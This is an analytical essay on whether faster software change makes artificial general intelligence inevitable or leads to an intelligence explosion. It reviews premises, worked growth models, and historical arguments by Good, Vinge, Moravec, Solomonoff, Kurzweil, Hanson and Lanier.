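# Does faster software adaptation make artificial general intelligence inevitable, or lead to an intelligence explosion?

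## The argument and its premises

The crossing-lines argument about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) is based on how fast machines and brains change. Engineers can change software faster than hardware, and both change far faster than natural selection changes brains. According to the argument, machine ability therefore rises while human ability stays nearly flat, so machines must eventually overtake humans. Some writers conclude that machines with the full range of human intellectual ability are inevitable. Others go further and expect a runaway process, or intelligence explosion, because machines that surpass their makers will also be better at making machines.

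Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do roughly the whole range of cognitive work that people can do, but definitions vary. The political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, require only that a system match or surpass human intelligence across a range of tasks. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, reports a common feeling among researchers that an AGI system must do about as well as people on most of the capabilities that tests measure.

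An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI systems, with each round of improvement coming faster than the last, though usage of this term varies too. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, apply it to any dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Alignment Forum's *Intelligence explosion*, an entry on a website for AI safety research, reserves the term "hard takeoff" for a stronger version, in which the feedback, once started, very quickly produces a very large leap in ability.

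### Five premises for arrival, one more for an explosion

In its strongest form the argument that AGI must arrive has five premises.

1. Machine ability and human ability lie on one scale, so that one can pass the other.
2. Software and hardware keep improving, and machine ability rises with them.
3. The rise continues up to human level and meets no ceiling on the way.
4. Human ability rises slowly or not at all.
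5. Nobody stops the work, and no catastrophe stops it either.

If all five hold, machine ability passes human ability at some date. The logic is sound, so a critic has to reject a premise. An intelligence explosion needs one more:

6. Greater machine ability speeds up the next improvement, by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of improving further.

Sam Harris (2016) gave a popular version of the argument in his TEDSummit talk, *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* He said that anyone who doubts that superintelligent AI is inevitable must find fault with one of three assumptions: that intelligence is information processing in physical systems, that people will keep improving their machines, and that humans are not near the peak of possible intelligence. To support the claim that work will continue (premises 2 and 5), he argues that intelligence is people's most valuable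 resource and that they want cures for Alzheimer's disease and cancer, so they will keep building better machines if they can. He qualifies this prediction with the words "unless we are interrupted", but thinks that only an event bad enough to destroy civilisation would stop them permanently.

His case against a ceiling (premise 3) starts from the brain, which is made of atoms and thinks flexibly across many domains. Physics therefore does not rule out general intelligence in matter. This is a good reply to anyone who believes a machine could never think, but a weaker one to someone who doubts that present methods will produce general intelligence. The brain shows only that some arrangement of matter reaches human level, and engineers may not know how to build it. Ord lists several ceilings well below the limits of intelligence itself. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of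 what physics allows, and the best possible neural network far short of the best possible algorithm. Training data may lack whole kinds of information, such as knowledge that people never put into words. Progress may stall even earlier because of some limitation in the systems it starts from. The standard answer, which Fisher and Severini find in the work of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, is that a new technology takes over whenever an old one levels off. That may be true, but it is an additional claim that the existence of brains does not support.

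Calling the outcome inevitable requires stronger support for every premise than calling it probable. Fisher and Severini separate writers who hold that a transformation by AI must come from those who hold that it probably will. They place the philosopher Nick Bostrom in the more cautious group because he made the outcome depend on two conditions, that present trends continue and that superintelligence proves technically feasible, and he thought both likely but neither certain. Doubts about the individual premises also add up, so someone who gives each of the five premises a 90% chance, and treats them as independent, should give the conclusion only about 59%.

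The two conclusions require different kinds of scale in premise 1. For AI to cross the human level, the scale only has to rank the machine above or below the human, so stretching or compressing it doesn't change the date of the crossing. For progress to accelerate, the sizes of the numbers must also be meaningful. Ord illustrates the difficulty with chess. Programs have improved at a roughly constant pace in Elo points, the standard rating of chess players, but an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, and on that measure the same programs have improved exponentially. Whether AI progress is speeding up can therefore depend on the choice of scale, even if general intelligence is a single quantity, which some researchers deny.

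One way to measure progress toward AGI is by computation. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Why AGI is closer than you think* replaces the question of when AGI will come with the question of when there will be enough computing power to emulate human performance faithfully on tasks that need general intelligence. Algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the computation needed to reach a given level of AI performance, then counts as extra hardware. The argument can now be plotted as two clean lines on one chart, but it depends entirely on the assumption that enough computation, used with methods like today's, produces general intelligence.

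### Three speeds of change

The argument compares how fast software, hardware and brains change. Software adaptation is the fastest. It means any change in what a machine can do that comes from new code, algorithms or training on the same hardware. Chan and colleagues note that a developer can put an improved AI system back to work on research almost immediately. Hardware is slower, because better chips typically require manufacturing and construction cycles that last years. Brains are by far the slowest, because a human generation lasts twenty to thirty years and natural selection needs many generations to spread an inherited change through a population.

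Different parts of software change at different speeds, however. In Ord's account, an AI system might redesign its own scaffold, the ordinary program that surrounds a model and organises its work, in seconds. Improving pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, takes months. On the hardware side, developing a successor to the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades. The fastest changes are also the most limited. Ord expects that a fixed model which kept rewriting its own scaffold would improve for a while and then stop, since the model itself would be the same as before. The figures of "hours" for software and "years" for chips therefore measure how often each can change, but not how much each change achieves.

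Popular versions of the argument also tend to confuse how fast software can change with how fast it runs. Harris observes that electronic circuits work about a million times faster than biochemical ones, and infers that a machine no smarter than a team of university researchers would do 20,000 years of their work in a week. This assumes that the machine would need no more sequential steps than the researchers' brains do. Even if the inference is right about what a machine of human ability could do, it gives no reason to think that one will exist.

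The human line is not completely flat, because people become more capable through schooling, writing and better tools, without any change to their brains. Premise 4 can allow for this, since it requires only that these gains be much slower than the machines' gains.

### A worked example

In this example, human-level ability is 1 and a machine starts at one thousandth of that. In the first case, the machine's ability doubles every year. Ten doublings multiply it by 1,024, so the machine passes human level after about 10 years.

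If progress instead gets harder, each doubling might take 20% longer than the one before (a year, then 1.2 years, then 1.44, and so on). The machine would still need about ten doublings, but they would take about 26 years in total.

In the third case, the machine's ability again doubles yearly at first but levels off at half of human level. Its path is an S-curve, which looks exponential early on and then flattens as it approaches a limit. The simplest equation for such a curve is the logistic, dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, where A is ability, k is the initial growth rate and K is the ceiling, here 0.5. While A is small, the second term is negligible and growth is nearly exponential. As A nears K, the two terms nearly cancel and growth slows toward zero, so the machine never reaches human level.

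| Year | Doubles every year | Each doubling takes 20% longer | Levels off at half of human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.014 | 0.030 |
| 10 | 1.02 | 0.065 | 0.34 |
| 20 | 1,049 | 0.45 | just under 0.5 |
| 26 | 67,109 | 1.03 | just under 0.5 |

A higher rate of change does not by itself determine how capable a machine eventually becomes. From year 2 to year 20, the machine that never reaches the target is ahead of the slowing machine, which does reach it. At year 10 it is five times as capable. An observer who ranked the two by their speed in the first decade would pick the wrong one. The early record would not have revealed the ceiling either, because at year 5 the machine that later levels off is only 6% below the machine that doubles forever, and any rough measure of ability would miss that gap.

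The table also shows why Harris's remark that "any progress is enough" is wrong. The machine in the last column makes progress every year forever and still stays below human level. Progress is enough only if the yearly gains do not shrink so fast that their sum stays below that level. A machine that gained a steady thousandth of human level each year would reach that level after 999 years. The argument therefore needs premise 3, though Harris is right that it does not depend on exponential growth, and it does not need a particular date.

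The assumption that human ability stays constant matters less than the usual version of the argument suggests. If human ability grew by 1% a year, far faster than natural selection could achieve, the machine that doubles yearly would reach human level less than two months later. The level chosen to define AGI can matter much more. If that level is ten times higher, because it is based on the best experts in every field rather than an ordinary adult, the machine that doubles yearly needs about 13 years instead of 10, and the slowing machine needs more than 50 instead of 26.

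### Arrival without an explosion

If the first machine keeps doubling once a year after it passes human level, it will be about a thousand times above that level by year 20, which would presumably change most of human life. This would not be an intelligence explosion in the strict sense, because each doubling would still take a year. An explosion requires the machine's own work to shorten the next doubling. If each doubling after the machine passed human level took 20% less time than the one before, the first ten would take about 3.6 years instead of ten.

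Premise 6 is that something like this shortening will happen. In the mechanism Chan and colleagues describe, AI systems that can do AI R&D, the research and engineering that produces new AI systems, enlarge the effective research workforce. The larger workforce then builds better systems, which enlarge it again. Chip design has long had a similar loop, in which better chips run better design tools, but people still do much of the work. AI might differ by taking over more of the work, so that each software advance would speed up a growing part of the research that leads to the next.

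Chan and colleagues identify at least four frictions that work against this. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Experiments need computing power and training needs data, and neither grows just because the workforce does. Some tasks may resist automation and hold up the rest, and some processes, such as long training runs, take time. The dispute over premise 6 is about whether the growth in research effort outweighs these frictions. Economists express this balance as a single number, the returns parameter. Someone can accept all five premises for AGI's arrival and still expect the frictions to outweigh the growth in research effort.

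An intelligence explosion also depends on Harris's third assumption, that human beings are nowhere near the peak of intelligence. If the peak were only twice human level, a machine could reach human level, double its intelligence once and then improve no further. Artificial general intelligence could arrive without this assumption, as long as the peak is not below human level.

An intelligence explosion could also begin without AGI. Chan and colleagues think AI R&D may well be automated before most other work, since it is mostly digital, has many clear measures of success and is the work AI companies know best. A system that automated it could start the feedback while still failing at much of what people do, and so falling short of AGI on any demanding definition.

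Rapid change also does not require an intelligence explosion in the strict sense, in which every round of improvement must outpace the last. Ord imagines that AI makes research ten times faster in a single step, without changing the shape of the progress curve. Society would then face a decade's worth of ordinary progress every year. Chan and colleagues' definition would count that as an intelligence explosion, but the strict one would not.

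## Machine speed against natural selection, 1965 to 2001

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The British mathematician I. J. Good coined the term "intelligence explosion". *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which later writers usually date to 1965, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion has four steps.

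1. An ultraintelligent machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine can therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines can design better ones again, so there is an intelligence explosion and human intelligence falls far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces the mechanism to an earlier text Good wrote in 1959, and quotes Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers".

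The third step holds up well. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, it is presumably about the best machine they could design. The machine is a better designer than they are, so it could improve on its own design if any improvement is possible. The fourth step is weaker, because Good's passage gives neither the size of each improvement nor the time it takes. Suppose the second machine is 10% better than the first, the third 5% better than the second, the fourth 2.5% better than the third, and so on. The machines then improve forever but never become more than about 21% better than the first one. An explosion follows only if the gains hold up while the time between them shrinks, although Good wrote that it would "unquestionably" follow.

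The passage also assumes the machine already exists, so it gives no reason to expect one. Good thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build one within the twentieth century. His reasons for optimism are clearer in the earlier essay *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), where he noted that programmers could change a program in minutes rather than weeks. He therefore expected work on AI to expand exponentially for about eight years. This is an early form of the claim that software adapts fast enough for machines to surpass people.

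Good also argued from evolution. Only about a million of the billions of years of evolution behind a human baby went into human forms, so he inferred that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's latent intelligence would then cost many times as much, and one with a baby Newton's only a small percentage more than that. People could educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good guessed that all this would happen by 1978.

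The argument's weak point is that it uses evolutionary time to judge engineering difficulty. By 1962 computers could play draughts and prove elementary theorems, but none could find its way around a garden as well as a lizard. The order in which abilities evolved was therefore a poor guide to the order in which engineers would reproduce them. The philosopher David Chalmers later made a more careful argument from evolution. Good did at least acknowledge that the absence of a ceiling was an assumption. He allowed that a brain with too many neurons might face insurmountable problems of organisation, and that machines might never rise above useful but uninspired work, but he considered it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed.

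### Vinge's ladder

Good compared the products of evolution with machines, and about thirty years later the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge compared the speeds of evolution and machines. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) described three ways of solving a problem, each much faster than the one before. Animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection, which can test a design only in a living animal. People can simulate the results of an action in their heads, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. Vinge thought that computers running such simulations at much higher speeds would bring a change as great as the one that separates people from the lower animals.

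This explains why thinking is so useful. Someone who wonders whether a branch will bear their weight can imagine falling instead of risking it. But a simulation is only as good as its model. If nobody knows how strong that kind of wood is, a million simulated climbs per second won't reveal it, and somebody has to load a branch until it breaks. Faster simulation therefore helps most in fields where people already understand the underlying rules, and much less where they still need facts about the world.

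Vinge based his dates on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He expected self-aware machines only after computers had become substantially more powerful than brains, because writing the software would probably take many false starts. He was also unsure how powerful brains were. At a 1992 workshop run by Thinking Machines Corporation, a supercomputer maker, most participants expected hardware to match the brain within ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons did far more computing than generally believed, in which case the machines of the day might be ten orders of magnitude short. If that minority was right, Vinge wrote, there might never be a runaway. Engineers would fail to automate the design of better hardware, and its progress would begin to level off in the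 early 2000s.

### Moravec's estimate of the brain

Most people at the workshop agreed with an estimate by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who set out a later version in *Brains, Eyes and Computers* (1998). He started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understand it unusually well and programmers had written robot vision software that does a similar job. He measured computing in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second.

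- A vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or one movement.
- The retina reports on about a million points per image, so one image takes about 100 million instructions.
- It handles about ten images per second, which makes 1,000 million instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
- The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so it is worth about 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

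The last line is the doubtful one because it assumes that all brain tissue does as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina. If Moravec had scaled by the number of neurons instead, his own counts of 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain would have given a ratio of only 1,000 and an answer a hundred times smaller. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, explains that he switched from neurons to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. His estimate for the brain rose from about 10¹² operations per second in the 1970s to 10¹³ in the 1980s and 10¹⁴ in the 1990s.

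Moravec checked his estimate of 100 million MIPS for the brain in two ways. First, the brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. If each stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes, or one megabyte per MIPS, which is the ratio computers have had for most of their history. Second, Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, rated the special chips of Deep Blue, the machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, at 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Neither check is strong, because one byte per synapse was a guess and nobody had measured how much of Kasparov's brain went into his chess.

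Moravec's estimate works out at 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he said was probably too few to simulate a real one. He had in mind efficient programs that reproduce what groups of a thousand neurons do together. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), he called scaling up from the retina to the whole brain "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges".

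Moravec based his forecast on the price of computing. Personal computers in 1999 were about a million times too weak to match a brain, a gap of twenty doublings. The gap would close in about twenty years at one doubling a year, the pace of the 1990s, or in about thirty at the slower pace of the 1980s. He therefore expected cheap machines with the power of a brain in the 2020s, or by about 2030.

He was close on raw arithmetic speed. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers, went on sale in January 2025 for $1,999, or roughly $1,000 in 1998 money. Its peak speed is about 100 trillion (10¹⁴) arithmetic operations per second, almost exactly his figure, although it reaches that peak only on highly parallel work. It is less certain that this speed matches a brain's. Joseph Carlsmith, in a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵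 operations per second would be enough, given the right software, and his main method gave a range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. The card falls inside that range, and the best data-centre chips exceed 10¹⁵ at the low precision that neural networks use.

He expected the first "universal robots" by about 2010, running at 5,000 MIPS and able to do almost any simple chore. Ordinary computers passed that speed before 2010, but nobody was selling such a robot by then. His forecast of how machines would learn was much more accurate. He predicted that large computers at the factory would work through huge training sets and that the makers would then copy the results into many smaller machines, much as AI companies now train a model once and run many copies.

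Better hardware also does little for AI until AI researchers have it. Moravec found that the typical AI program had about 1 MIPS to work with from 1960 to 1990. Computers became far cheaper in those decades, but budgets fell just as fast, from $10 million for a machine in the mid-1960s to $10,000 for a workstation in the late 1980s. John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser and a founder of AI research, thought that 1 MIPS was enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. In reply, Moravec pointed to the 1990s, when researchers got 100 MIPS and, after decades of failure, built robots that drove across countries and programs that recognised speech. This is good evidence that lack of computing power had been one obstacle, but it doesn't rule out others.

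### Brains and computer memory on one chart

In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec went on to compare how fast nervous systems had grown in size since the Cambrian period, when animals with nervous systems appeared, with how fast the memory of common large computers had grown since 1940.

| Nervous systems | Approximate neurons or bits | Computers |
|---|---|---|
| Wormlike animals, over 570 million years ago | A few hundred | 1940 |
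| First fish, 470 million years ago | 100,000 | 1955 |
| Amphibians, 370 million years ago | A few million | 1965 |
| Small mammals, 220 million years ago | 100 million or more | 1985 |
| Early primates, after 65 million years ago | Several billion | 1995 |
| Apes, 30 million years ago | Tens of billions | 2000 |
| Humans, today | 100 billion | 2005 (forecast) |

Computers took 65 years to cover the range that nervous systems covered in about 570 million, so they grew about nine million times faster. Moravec rounded this to a decade of computer growth for every hundred million years of nervous system growth, and wrote that engineers seemed to be re-evolving mind "at ten million times the original speed".

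He admitted that equating one bit with one neuron was arbitrary, but pointed out that another conversion rate would leave the slope unchanged. He was right, and the ten-million-fold ratio would stay the same too, but the date of the crossing depends on the conversion rate. By his estimate of one byte per synapse, a human brain stores about 8,000 bits per neuron. Computers would then need thirteen more doublings to match it. At the chart's average pace of one every 2.3 years, that moves the crossing from 2005 to about 2035.

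The chart also measures memory capacity, which gives a system no skill if the memory holds nothing useful. Chess shows how differently capacity and skill can grow. Moravec reports that between 1956 and 1997 chess machines' ratings rose from 800 to over 2,700, while the number of move sequences they could examine grew ten-million-fold. Even if the extra searching accounted for the whole gain, each doubling of it added only about 80 points. A later blog post from CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy, makes the same point against Good: ratings rose in a nearly straight line for more than thirty years while computing power grew exponentially. The rating scale is logarithmic, as Ord notes, so the straight line doesn't prove that progress in chess was slow, but growth in hardware still can't be treated as growth in skill.

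Evolution also had no goal of enlarging brains. By Moravec's account, dinosaurs already had several billion neurons when the first small mammals appeared, and the situation changed only slowly until the dinosaurs died out 65 million years ago. Larger brains may not have been worth the extra food they required, so this slow period may be weak evidence of how fast natural selection can enlarge a brain. Computer buyers, by contrast, wanted more memory and paid for it every year. The ratio of ten million therefore compares a deliberate effort with a side effect, and does not measure the relative power of engineering and evolution.

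Ray Kurzweil turned the same comparison into a general law. In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he claimed that evolutionary systems, including life and technology, tend to change at an exponentially increasing rate because each stage produces better means of making the next. Evolution produced people who could design things deliberately, and people then produced writing, scientific method and computers. He concluded that the twenty-first century would see about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. Doubling the rate every ten years gives roughly that total, since ten years at each of 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024 times the 2001 rate comes to 20,460 years of progress.

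Kurzweil's mathematical model is simpler than his law of accelerating returns. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. V is proportional to W, and W grows at a rate proportional to V, so dW/dt = kW, which is ordinary exponential growth. If spending N also grows exponentially, the equation becomes dW/dt = kNW, and the growth rate itself grows exponentially. W then rises faster than any exponential, though it is still finite at every date. This result depends on k staying constant, which means that each piece of knowledge must help produce the next as easily as the last one did. The model covers only computing power. To extend it to intelligence, Kurzweil needed software to keep pace, a claim he defended separately. To extend it to "progress" in general, he needed a way to measure progress. Counting milestones is a poor measure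 because people remember recent inventions in more detail than ancient ones.

### Doublings that add up to four years

A stronger version of the argument takes human-level machines for granted and puts them to work on making computers faster. The AI theorist Ray Solomonoff supplied the equations. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, let c be the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, and x the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. With R as the rate of spending on artificial researchers,

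dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

The first equation says that money adds researchers, and adds more of them as computing gets cheaper. The second says that a larger community cuts the price faster. Solomonoff set A at 0.173, so that a community of constant size would halve the price every four years. Together the equations give

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

A quantity that grows in proportion to its own square becomes infinite at a definite date, whereas one that grows in proportion to itself grows exponentially but stays finite. If a year's spending at the starting price buys as much research capacity as the whole human community has (R = 1), that date is about 4.6 years away. With a tenth of that spending it is about 11 years away, and with a hundredth it is about 21.5 years away, less than five times as long as at R = 1.

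Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that in science such a result usually means the equations have stopped being valid. The weak point in his argument was the assumption that the price of computing would keep falling steadily. Past falls had required radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, and he admitted that expecting more of them was "a faith based on performance of the past". His more modest estimate was a scientific community at least a hundred times as large. He was also unsure when the process would start, because it needed a general theory of problem solving, which he thought might take 1 to 50 years to develop.

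Eliezer Yudkowsky, later an influential writer on the risks of AI, gave the idea its simplest form. Hanson (1996), an economist replying to him on the Extropians mailing list, quotes the argument. Computing power doubles every two years. Once the researchers are themselves computers, it doubles every two *subjective* years, that is, two years as the researchers experience them. The first doubling takes two years, and the researchers then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on:

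2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years

By this calculation, computing power becomes infinite after four years. The arithmetic is correct, but the result holds only if every part of the two-year cycle speeds up along with the researchers' thinking. A new chip also needs a factory, machine tools, materials and test runs. Suppose thinking takes 18 months of the original two years, physical work takes the other six, and only the thinking speeds up.

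| Doubling | Everything speeds up | Six months of physical work stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2nd | 1 year | 1.25 years |
| 3rd | 0.5 years | 0.875 years |
| 4th | 0.25 years | 0.69 years |
| First ten together | 4.0 years | 8.0 years |
| All later doublings | almost no time | just over 0.5 years each |

In the last column, computing power rises only about eightfold in the first four years, then doubles roughly every six months. This growth is very fast, but it never becomes infinite. The same holds even if the fixed part of each step lasts only a day, because an endless series of one-day steps takes forever. For computing power to become infinite by a finite date, as in the original series, the machines would also have to speed up factories and experiments without limit. They might shorten the physical work considerably through better automation or fewer test runs,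 which would allow a short burst of very rapid growth before the remaining delays slowed it.

Other members of the list disputed the starting point. Kitchen (1996) noted that computers already helped to design their successors, through circuit simulators, automatic layout tools and even spreadsheets, and that the number of designers had grown too. The two-year doubling had therefore never come from unaided minds working at constant speed. He expected intelligent machines to shorten the doubling time and then leave it roughly constant. Leitl (1996) denied that computing power was still doubling every two years, since memory bandwidth had hardly risen and chip-printing methods would soon reach their limits. The graphics card of 2025 shows that his pessimism was premature. Moravec's figures give Kitchen's point some support. Between the late 1960s and the late 1990s, computing power per dollar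 doubled about twenty times while the doubling time fell from two years to one. If better tools had shortened the cycle as Yudkowsky's rule requires, the doubling time would have halved after every doubling instead of once in about twenty doublings.

Two years later, in a longer debate on the same mailing list (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), Hanson, who collected the posts, asked what the doubling time was supposed to depend on. If it depended on the total thinking done by humanity, it should have shortened as the population tripled after 1930, but it had not shortened enough to match. If it depended on the number of people in computer research, then doubling their number next year should halve the doubling time, which he did not believe. Nor did he think that a crowd of computer researchers in 1700 would have achieved much. Yudkowsky conceded that the series "does not describe a plausible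 situation". He had meant it to illustrate positive feedback, and considered it a minimum case because it left out any improvement in the quality of thought. But it also left out every physical delay, so it was not a minimum case.

Vinge had already doubted that speed was the important thing. He called a mind that is only faster than a human's "weakly superhuman", and asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for what would feel to it like a thousand years, would ever reach a human insight. Good expected computer components to pulse about a million times faster than the brain's, but thought that an ultraintelligent machine would still need an enormous number of them working in parallel. The brain makes up for its slow parts by using billions of them at once, so comparing the speed of single parts exaggerates the machine's advantage.

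### Culture and tools as the human line

All these comparisons use natural selection to measure how fast people change, so they leave out schooling, writing and tools. Hanson used this omission against Vinge, arguing that progress had sped up greatly over the last hundred thousand years without any change in the speed of the "processors involved", meaning human brains. He added that computers had become vastly faster over the last century with little effect on the rate of progress. Hal Finney answered that computers might still be too small a part of the world's total brainpower to matter, and that they would dominate it within a few decades. Hanson replied that even then the total would double perhaps every two years, which might fall short of the sudden change that Vinge described.

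Computing power that doubled every two years would still be growing about twelve times as fast as the world economy. World output, which Hanson suggested as a measure of progress, was growing by about 3% a year in the 1990s and so doubling about every 23 years. The comparison is rough, because output and computing power are different things and computers contributed to output. But the gap between machines and human civilisation was far smaller than the factor of ten million that Moravec found between machines and evolution.

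Damien Sullivan, another writer in the debate among Finney and colleagues, thought that people had already built something like superintelligence. Language, writing, money and law let them form firms that carry out projects no single mind could grasp, and he had heard that no one person fully understands a Boeing 747. Paper gives an engineer a larger memory, and computers test ideas faster and more accurately than any engineer could, which frees the engineer to think of new ones. Sullivan wrote that machines that thought of the ideas themselves would be the obvious next step, but he saw no reason why that step should turn exponential growth into an explosion.

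Human ability can therefore mean several things on the chart. The line for a brain without schooling or tools is almost flat, and it is a poor guide to what people can do. An educated person with pen and paper is more capable, and this line rises over generations as knowledge grows. A team with the best computers improves as fast as its computers do. In 1993 Vinge guessed that someone with a doctorate and a good workstation could get top marks on any written intelligence test. A machine cannot easily overtake such a team, since the team can use the same machine. The crossing that matters for the argument is the point at which people may add nothing to the machine's work.

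If machine ability doubles every year, cultural gains barely delay the crossing, as the earlier worked example showed. The objection weakens the reasoning behind the forecast more than the forecast itself. Machines clearly change faster than genes, but the relevant comparison is with institutions and technologies, which change over years and decades. Dolgikh (2024), in *The Trap of Presumed Equivalence*, repeats the older comparison, contrasting biological systems, which evolve over "planetary timescales", with artificial ones that can change in real time. He concludes that the distance between the two will keep growing, meaning that the two kinds of intelligence will become more different. He rejects the human scale as a measure of AI, so a growing distance does not mean that one has passed the other.

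A trained program can be copied in full, which gives machines one advantage that culture lacks. A member of the mailing list pointed out that cultural evolution is Lamarckian, since people can pass on what they learn during their lives, and another answered that all of an AI's evolution would be of this kind. Hanson accepted that this should make AI faster, other things being equal, but wanted to know how much faster and whether other things were equal. Moravec and Solomonoff had given part of the answer. A person needs about twenty years of upbringing and education to absorb what earlier generations knew, and every new person has to start again. A machine that receives a copy of a trained program needs very little education, and all machines can gain what one has discovered as soon as somebody installs the new version.

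## Whether software improves as hardware does, 2000 to 2013

Forecasters in the 1990s started from the price and speed of chips, and mostly assumed that suitable programs would follow. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, attacked that assumption in *One Half a Manifesto*, a 2000 essay on the website Edge. He accepted the hardware trend, and thought that a computer a million times faster than his own might be a cheap consumer product in about thirty years. But programmers did not seem to write much better software as their computers got faster, which he called a "Great Shame" of computer science.

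### Lanier's reverse Moore's Law

Moore's Law is the popular name for the steady exponential improvement of computer hardware. Lanier saw a "reverse Moore's Law" in software, where programs become slower and more bloated as processors speed up and memory gets cheaper, until they have used up the new capacity. He admitted this was not entirely fair, because speech recognition and translation had improved.

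Lanier's example was a program that indexes the files on a laptop so the owner can search their contents. Around 1990 the job took about an hour. Ten years later, on a far faster laptop, it ran overnight. He gave several causes. The work often grows faster than the amount of data, and disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections to the disks. Large programs also accumulate old code whose parts conflict in subtle ways, and programmers hurrying to release a new version rarely make the code easier for later programmers to work on.

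The first cause could account for the whole delay. A processor that doubles in speed every eighteen months is about 100 times faster after ten years. Suppose the number of files also grows 100-fold and the work grows as the 1.5th power of that number. The job then involves 1,000 times as much work and takes ten hours instead of one, although the program is no worse than before. On the original files it would finish in 36 seconds. This shows that growing demand can absorb the gains from hardware, a weaker claim than that software deteriorates.

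Some researchers hoped to evolve software instead of writing it, by generating many variants, keeping the best and varying those again. Lanier enjoyed doing such work himself. After more than a decade of this research worldwide, he saw impressive isolated results but nothing that improved software in general. He thought evolution was good at optimising but bad at strategy, because it easily gets stuck on a design that no small change can improve.

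Lanier's argument about layers challenges the idea that fast change must win. He observed that software and living things both build up layers that change at different speeds, and that the slow layers protect the fast ones. A stable operating system lets programmers rewrite applications freely. Bacteria quickly evolve resistance to antibiotics, while evolution as a whole stays slow. Some of his colleagues thought one fast layer would be enough, because a neural network running on Linux might grow until it had a moment of insight and rewrote the operating system beneath it. Lanier answered that in every known example "a layer that can change fast also can't change very much". Germs, for example, adapt to a new drug quickly but would need a very long time to evolve into owls.

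Lanier's rule has exceptions. Human culture has changed a great deal, although it depends on genes that change much more slowly. A neural network can also change enormously in training while the program that trains it stays the same. The rule is a good warning against judging a system by its fastest part, but it doesn't show how much that part can change.

### Kurzweil's reply

Ray Kurzweil, whose general law of accelerating returns was one of Lanier's targets, replied in July 2001 in *One Half of an Argument* (Kurzweil, 2001). He invited Lanier to try getting real work done on a fifteen-year-old computer. He argued that delays persist because users keep asking for more functions, and that if they stopped asking, faster chips would soon eliminate the waiting. This explanation fits the indexing example well. Kurzweil also denied that complex software has to be brittle, pointing to the programs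 that land aircraft and monitor patients in critical care.

Kurzweil's evidence of progress in software was speech recognition. In 1985, $5,000 bought a program that recognized 1,000 words, could not follow continuous speech and needed three hours of training. By 2001, $50 bought one that recognized 100,000 words, followed continuous speech and needed five minutes of training. The number of words per dollar had risen 10,000-fold. But the example does not separate improvements in software from improvements in hardware. At Kurzweil's own figure for processors, one doubling a year, the computing power a dollar buys would have risen about 65,000-fold in those sixteen years. Software also gets cheaper when more customers share the cost of writing it.

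Kurzweil estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, and stressed that this was still exponential growth. Over thirty years, though, that rate multiplies productivity by 32, while a yearly doubling multiplies processor performance per dollar by about a billion. His own figures therefore support much of Lanier's complaint about how people write software.

Kurzweil accused Lanier of "engineer's pessimism", meaning that he was too immersed in today's difficulties to see the trend. He recalled that biochemists in 1985 had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome and doubted that anyone could finish in fifteen years. If output doubles every year, the job is complete in the fourteenth year. But the biochemists could tell what fraction they had done because a genome has a known length, whereas nobody in 2001 could say what fraction of the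 software for general intelligence existed.

Kurzweil's main answer was that programmers could copy this software from the brain. He cited Lloyd Watts, who had modelled more than a dozen brain regions that process sound. When used as the front end of a speech recogniser, the models could pick out one speaker against background noise, which earlier systems could not. Kurzweil expected detailed models of all of the brain's several hundred regions within thirty years.

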